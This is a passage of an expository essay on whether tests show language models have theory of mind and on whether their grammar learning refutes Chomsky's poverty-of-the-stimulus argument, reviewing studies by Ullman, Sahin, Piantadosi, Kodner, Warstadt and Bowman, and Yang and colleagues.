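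Failing an altered test is not conclusive either. Kosinski mentions underprivileged children who failed an intelligence test question because they did not know what a regatta was. A model may likewise fail because it misses an ordinary fact about bags, even if it could have worked out Sam's belief from that fact.

A high score can mislead in the same way. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared two families of models with 1,907 people. LLaMA2 did better than people at recognizing unintentionally tactless remarks, but further tests suggested that it might simply tend to say that people do not know things. GPT-4 did badly on the same questions, apparently because it avoided committing to an answer rather than because it could not make the inference.

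Researchers still disagree about whether language models have theory of mind, and many now want a different kind of evidence. Pang and colleagues call for tests whose patterns differ radically from those in the published literature, and for several lines of evidence that support the same conclusion. Other researchers have started to study the models' internal workings.

In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) mainly studied the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They found a group of components in its middle layers that track whether a representation of the world differs from the current state of the world. These components responded similarly to stories about photographs. If someone photographs a cat in a basket and the cat then moves to a box, the photograph still shows it in the basket. To identify what the photograph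 shows, a model has to keep the old situation separate from the new one, but it does not have to think about anyone's mind. The same pattern appeared in tasks that did not use ordinary language.

So a model can solve much of a false-belief problem with mechanisms that are not specific to understanding minds. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also takes steps specific to beliefs. People may use general mechanisms for the same purpose, and if they do, finding such mechanisms in a model would be no reason to deny that it reads minds. Attributing a false belief may mostly consist of keeping track of an outdated picture of the world and of who has it.

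Ullman's alterations are useful here because a belief can change when a photograph does not. When John walks into a room and sees the cat through the side of a glass box, he now believes the cat is in the box, but a photograph of the cat in its old place stays out of date. A system that tracked only whether the cat had moved since John last saw it would predict that he will look in the wrong container. To get both the original and altered stories right, it also has to use what John can see to work out what he now believes.

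## Whether learning a language requires inborn grammar

Trott and colleagues used GPT-3 to estimate how much a child could learn about other people's beliefs from language. Linguists have argued since the 1960s about whether a child could learn a language without being born with some knowledge of grammar. Noam Chomsky, the most influential of them, claimed that learning a language requires this inborn knowledge. Language models now write grammatical English although nobody builds grammar into them, so they seem to refute Chomsky's claim, as Deep Blue seemed to refute Hofstadter's claim about chess. This dispute has produced the most careful account of what a machine must lack before we can learn anything about people from its success.

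### The argument from the poverty of the stimulus

To form a yes/no question, English speakers move an auxiliary, a helping verb such as "is" or "might", to the front of a sentence. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2022), in *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus*, give the example "The cat that is running might jump". It becomes "Might the cat that is running jump?" and never "Is the cat that running might jump?" A child who is working out how to do this could consider two rules:

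- The *first-auxiliary rule* moves whichever auxiliary comes first.
- The *main-auxiliary rule* moves the auxiliary of the main clause, wherever it stands.

The main-auxiliary rule is correct. To apply it, a child has to know how words group into phrases, because the "is" in "that is running" belongs to a description of the cat. But nearly all the questions children hear fit both rules. "Your dog is hungry" has only one auxiliary, so either rule turns it into "Is your dog hungry?"

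Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, cite an estimate that sentences which distinguish the rules make up less than 0.1% of what adults say to children. They also cite a 1987 experiment in which children aged from three to about four and a half formed such questions correctly 38% of the time, and children from that age to almost six did so 80% of the time. They set out Chomsky's argument in five steps, roughly as follows:

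1. A child has to find the right rule among many possible ones.
2. What the child hears is limited and ambiguous, and does not rule out most of the wrong rules.
3. Children reliably find the right rule anyway.
4. It is hard to see how a general-purpose learner could do this from the same evidence.
5. So children must have inborn biases, specific to language, that guide them to the right rule.

The second and fourth steps are the hardest to check. Lan and colleagues explain that someone who searches recordings of adult speech for the crucial sentences may overlook indirect evidence, such as other constructions that reveal how words group into phrases. The search can also overstate the evidence, because a learner might treat a few crucial sentences as noise. Training a neural network on the same speech is a more direct way to find out what someone could learn from it.

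Whether such an experiment can refute a claim about grammar depends on the claim. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that people sometimes confuse two claims about whether grammar can be learned, and that both differ from a claim about what children are actually born with.

- The *in-principle claim* is that no learner can acquire grammar from examples without inborn grammar, however many examples it gets.
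- The *developmental claim* is that no learner can do so from the kind and amount of language that children hear.
- *Nativism* is the view that children are in fact born with knowledge of grammar.

### Piantadosi's case against Chomsky

In early 2023, the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi asked ChatGPT to turn "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain" into a question. It correctly moved the second "is" to the front. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, first circulated in 2023, Piantadosi (2024) argues that such models capture almost all the key facts of grammar without the inborn constraints that linguists had called necessary. He concludes that they "essentially lay this issue to rest".

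The success of language models is a strong argument against the claim that learning a language without inborn grammar is impossible in principle. Some linguists believed they could prove that claim. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that for many classes of languages, no learner that sees only correct sentences can be certain of eventually settling on the right grammar. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, says that people have widely misread this as proof that children need inborn grammar. The theorem shows only that success isn't guaranteed under assumptions that real childhoods are very unlikely to meet, so a learner may still succeed in practice, as language models do.

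Whether children need inborn grammar to learn a language is a separate question. Piantadosi concedes that the models learn from "truly titanic datasets" compared with what children hear, though he predicts that small changes to the models' design will let them learn from little data. Millière accepts that the models undermine the claim that learning a language requires inborn grammar in principle, but he calls it "somewhat premature" to say that they refute Chomsky's approach.

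### The reply from Kodner, Payne and Heinz

Kodner, Payne and Heinz reply in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) that learning from so much text avoids the problem Chomsky raised. Children hear at most about ten million words a year. At that rate, a child would need about 20,000 years to hear the 200 billion words that GPT-3 learned from.

Kodner and colleagues also doubt that a learner can succeed with little data unless it has constraints. Piantadosi had cited a proof that a learner can find the right grammar among all the languages a computer could generate. But the learner in that proof makes calculations that no computer can carry out, and the proof sets no realistic limit on data. Learning quickly from little evidence requires narrowing the range of rules to consider. If small models ever succeed, Kodner and colleagues argue, it will be because of their built-in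 biases, which they suggest would be a form of *universal grammar*, Chomsky's name for the inborn knowledge.

That uses the term too broadly. A preference for simple patterns, or a short memory that favors recent words, also narrows the range of rules, but neither is knowledge of grammar. Chomsky concludes that the biases are specific to language, but the mathematics does not require them to be.

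Their other objections concern how the models work. GPT-3 can refer back to the exact wording of about 2,000 words (or pieces of words), and no person has a working memory like that. Models also make different mistakes than children do while learning. Children often say "feeled" for "felt", but very rarely treat a regular verb as irregular, as in "wang" for "winged". Neural networks have repeatedly failed to reproduce this imbalance. Kodner and colleagues compare learning about children from language models to learning about birds from airplanes, and they cite Guest and Martin's two clocks.

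The comparison with airplanes is a good reason not to treat ChatGPT as a model of a child's mind. But it does not support the in-principle claim, because airplanes show that flying does not require flapping wings. The models' success does not refute the developmental claim, because that claim is about what a learner can get from a child's experience, and the models learn from different data. A difference in mechanism also does not mean that linguists can ignore the models. *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025) calls such dismissals "short-sighted", because the models learn nontrivial parts of the structure of language.

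### Warstadt and Bowman's condition

In the 13th century, the emperor Frederick II reportedly had children raised without hearing any language to find out which one they would speak. Researchers can't repeat such experiments on children, but they can withhold any data they choose from a neural network. *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition* (Warstadt and Bowman, 2022) works out when the results also apply to people.

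They define an *advantage* as any inborn bias or feature of the surroundings that makes a learner more likely to succeed. To test whether an advantage is necessary, researchers remove it and see whether the network still learns. For example, suppose they want to know whether a child must hear sentences as deeply nested as "I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives" to learn that the last word should be "lives" and not "live". They delete all such sentences from the network's training text, train the network, and test it on new sentences of this kind.

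If the network succeeds, it did not need those sentences. We can conclude that children do not need them either only if we know that the network had no other substantial advantage over a child that could explain its success. GPT-3 fails this condition because it learned from far more language than any child hears. Success is more informative when a network learns from no more language than a child does. The network's disadvantages do not weaken the inference, because if it succeeds without seeing anything or talking to anybody, a child who can do both should succeed too.

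We learn less when a network fails, because it may have needed the missing sentences or something else that children have, such as sight, tone of voice or conversation. To show that children need a particular advantage, researchers would have to build a network that has everything else a child has and find that it still fails. That is much harder than taking away a network's advantages.

But advantages are not always easy to recognize. According to one hypothesis, children's poor memory helps them learn grammar by making them concentrate on short stretches of speech. If so, a network's excellent memory could make grammar harder for it to learn.

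Warstadt and Bowman also define an inborn advantage mathematically. Let e be a learning environment, such as one childhood's worth of speech, and let P(e) be its probability. Let L(e) be the grammar that learner L arrives at in that environment, and let H* be the set of grammars that a normal native speaker might have. The learner's innate advantage is then

A(L, H*) = the sum of P(e) over every e for which L(e) is in H*.

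A learner's innate advantage is the probability that it will end up with a normal grammar in a randomly chosen childhood. If a baby would do so in 99% of childhoods and a network in 30%, the network has the smaller innate advantage, so its success in one of those childhoods cannot be due to a better start than the baby's. Nobody can measure this probability for a baby, as Warstadt and Bowman admit, so researchers have to judge it from what they know about networks and people.

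Kodner and colleagues reply that failures are more informative than successes, partly because a network can pass many grammar tests by a shortcut. BLiMP, a widely used test that Warstadt and Bowman helped to create, includes sentences meant to check whether a model makes a verb agree with a distant subject. In two thirds of these sentences, the subject is next to the verb. In the rest, a model could get full marks by always making the verb agree with the leftmost noun.

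An early test of yes/no questions had a similar flaw. Linzen (2018) recounts in *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* that a network correctly preferred "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" to "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?" But a program that predicts each word only from the one before it, and so cannot represent the main-auxiliary rule, had the same preference because "who is" is a more common pair than "who crying".

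The possibility of shortcuts is a good reason to distrust a particular success, but it does not make failures more informative about what learning requires. Kodner and colleagues also argue that a failure shows that a particular network, trained in a particular way, is not a good model of the human mind. That may be right, but even if a network is a bad model of children, its success can still refute the claim that nothing could learn a rule without inborn grammar, while its failure leaves open whether another network would succeed.

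### Networks are not blank slates

Removing advantages from the training text does not remove those in the network's design. In *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing*, Baroni (2022) argues that modern networks are "linguistic theories, not blank slates". He describes an experiment by Kharitonov and Chaabouni, who trained four kinds of network on four examples: *aabaa* gives *b*, *bbabb* gives *a*, *aaaaa* gives *a*, and *bbbbb* gives *b*. The answer could be the middle letter or the third letter, which are the same in a five-letter string.

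The networks then received longer strings, such as *aaabaaa*, where the middle letter is *b* and the third is *a*. Transformers and one other kind of network strongly preferred the middle letter, and the remaining two kinds strongly preferred the third. The examples favored neither rule, so the preference must have come from the networks' designs. Baroni treats the middle-letter rule as a simple version of a structure-based rule, like the main-auxiliary rule.

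Warstadt and Bowman answer that a network can start with some biases, since every learner needs them to generalize beyond the examples it has seen. It can still show that inborn grammar is unnecessary if it has no biases specific to language and its general biases are no stronger than a person's. But it may be hard to say which biases are specific to language. People also use nested structures in music and in sorting things into categories, so a preference for such structures could be inborn without being knowledge of grammar.

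A preference for the middle letter is also very different from English grammar. Warstadt and Bowman cite experiments in which transformers with no earlier training did not consistently choose the structural rule for yes/no questions. So Baroni's example shows that a network's design affects what it learns, but not that transformers have a general advantage in learning grammar.

Chomsky and others have raised almost the opposite objection. They argue that networks learn "impossible" languages, which break rules that all human languages follow, as easily as real ones. Millière cites experiments by Kallini and colleagues in which networks with GPT-2's design learned ordinary English more efficiently than scrambled versions of it. These results weaken the objection, but they also support Baroni, because they suggest that the design suits human language better than some impossible languages.

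### Models trained on what a child might hear

Several teams have trained networks on about as much language as a child hears, which removes the networks' largest advantage. Millière lists ten such studies and judges that nine give at least moderate support to the view that networks can learn the grammar in question. In one of them, Misra and Mahowald deleted every phrase of the type "a beautiful five days" from 100 million words of text. The networks still learned that such phrases are acceptable, probably from related, more common ones. This result counts against the assumption that a learner needs direct examples of a rule to acquire it.

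The one negative study in Millière's list tested yes/no questions. Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, trained two kinds of network on 9.6 million words from transcripts of speech that children had heard. They offered the networks six versions of each question, instead of the two used in earlier studies, to cover more of the rules the networks might have learned. For "The dog who has seen a boy did try", the correct version is "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?" Both kinds of network chose a version based at least partly on word order more than 70% of the time, though they learned many other facts about grammar from the same transcripts. The result supports the developmental claim for yes/no questions but, as Yedetore and colleagues point out, only if children learn from words alone.

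Yang and colleagues have made the broadest comparison. They trained networks on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words, mostly of speech at the three smaller sizes. By their estimate, children have heard about 10 to 50 million words between the ages of three and five. Besides yes/no questions, they tested three rules:

- *Binding*: "The boy said the girl likes herself" is correct, but "The boy said the girl likes himself" is not, because a word like "himself" must refer to somebody in its own clause.
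- *Islands*: "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is correct, but "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not, because a question word cannot come from certain parts of a sentence.
- *Wanna*: "When do you wanna laugh?" is correct, but "Who do you wanna laugh?" is not, because there "who" is the one laughing.

A network got an item right if it assigned a higher probability to the correct sentence than to the incorrect one, so guessing would score 50%. At the three smaller sizes, the researchers also trained networks on text with all direct examples of the rules removed. The table's 10-million-word results use this filtered text. The table also includes a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four.

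| Rule | Four-word model, 10 million words | Transformer, 10 million | Transformer, 100 million | Older children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 60.7% | 55.7% | 51.9% | 80% (about 4½ to almost 6) |
| Binding | 45.3% | 52.8% | 73.1% | 89% (6 to 6½) |
| Islands | 58.3% | 68.2% | 81.5% | 78% to 93% (4 to 5, by type) |
| Wanna | 77.4% | 77.7% | 92.1% | not available |

Children did different tasks, such as saying a question aloud or acting out a sentence, so their scores are only roughly comparable with the networks'.

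Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn something about all four rules from only 10 million words, without direct examples. The transformer did score above chance on all four. But the four-word model, which cannot represent how a long sentence fits together, scored higher than the transformer on yes/no questions and matched it on "wanna". The transformer's scores on those two rules are therefore poor evidence that it learned them. The result for islands is better evidence, because the transformer scored ten points higher than the four-word model. That result counts against the developmental claim for islands.

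The transformer's accuracy on binding rose steadily with more text but reached only about 73% at 100 million words, and another kind of network reached 76%. Children get about 90% right by age six, after hearing fewer words. More text of this kind did not help the transformer at all on yes/no questions, Chomsky's example. GPT-2, which has the same design but was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 78.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on every type of item in the test. So a learner can apparently master all four rules from enough text. This counts against the in-principle claim, but the developmental claim remains plausible for yes/no questions and binding.

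Yang and colleagues tried giving a network three biases that children might have: practice on nested brackets before any English, attention guided by diagrams of sentence structure, and a short memory that gradually lengthened. The diagrams and the short memory improved scores on general grammar tests the most, but none of the biases consistently helped with the four rules. The diagrams helped most with binding and yes/no questions. That gives some support to Chomsky, who thinks children are born expecting language to have such structure. But a separate program drew the diagrams, whereas a child has to work out each sentence's structure alone.

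### What failure on a child's input can show

Lan and colleagues argue that failures can support the developmental claim if the learner is good enough. They tested four models trained on between about eight years' and a hundred lifetimes' worth of language. All four rated "I know who you talked with yesterday" as better than "I know who you talked with Mary yesterday". But they did not adequately learn when a second gap makes a sentence acceptable. For example, "I know who Mary talked to yesterday and will insult you tomorrow" is wrong, but removing "you" makes it correct because "who" then goes with both verbs.

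Lan and colleagues showed that at least one of the models did better after training on text with richer evidence. They tentatively conclude that ordinary text does not contain enough evidence for a learner without a bias toward the right rule. Their argument from failure is better than most, because the improvement makes it less likely that the models were simply bad learners. But the improvement also suggests that a network can learn more of the rule from examples, so the result does not support the in-principle claim.

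It still does not follow that children need inborn grammar, because they get more than words. A child who hears "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" may be looking at a barking dog and an empty bowl, which could help the child group the words. Yang and colleagues point out that blind children also learn language, so sight cannot be essential. But blind children can touch things, hear tones of voice and have conversations, none of which the networks could do.

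Small networks may also keep some advantages over children. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, in *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks*, objects that networks and children differ in their surroundings and their resources for learning even when they receive similar amounts of language. In Yang and colleagues' experiment on biases, for instance, the networks went through the same 10 million words ten times, whereas a child hears most sentences once.

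If a network with no such advantages eventually learned all four rules from what a five-year-old has heard, that would refute the developmental claim for those rules and remove the main argument for nativism. Nativism could still be true, however. As Warstadt and Bowman point out, a child born with useful knowledge has a head start over one who must acquire it, so evolution might have made some grammar inborn even if children could have learned it.
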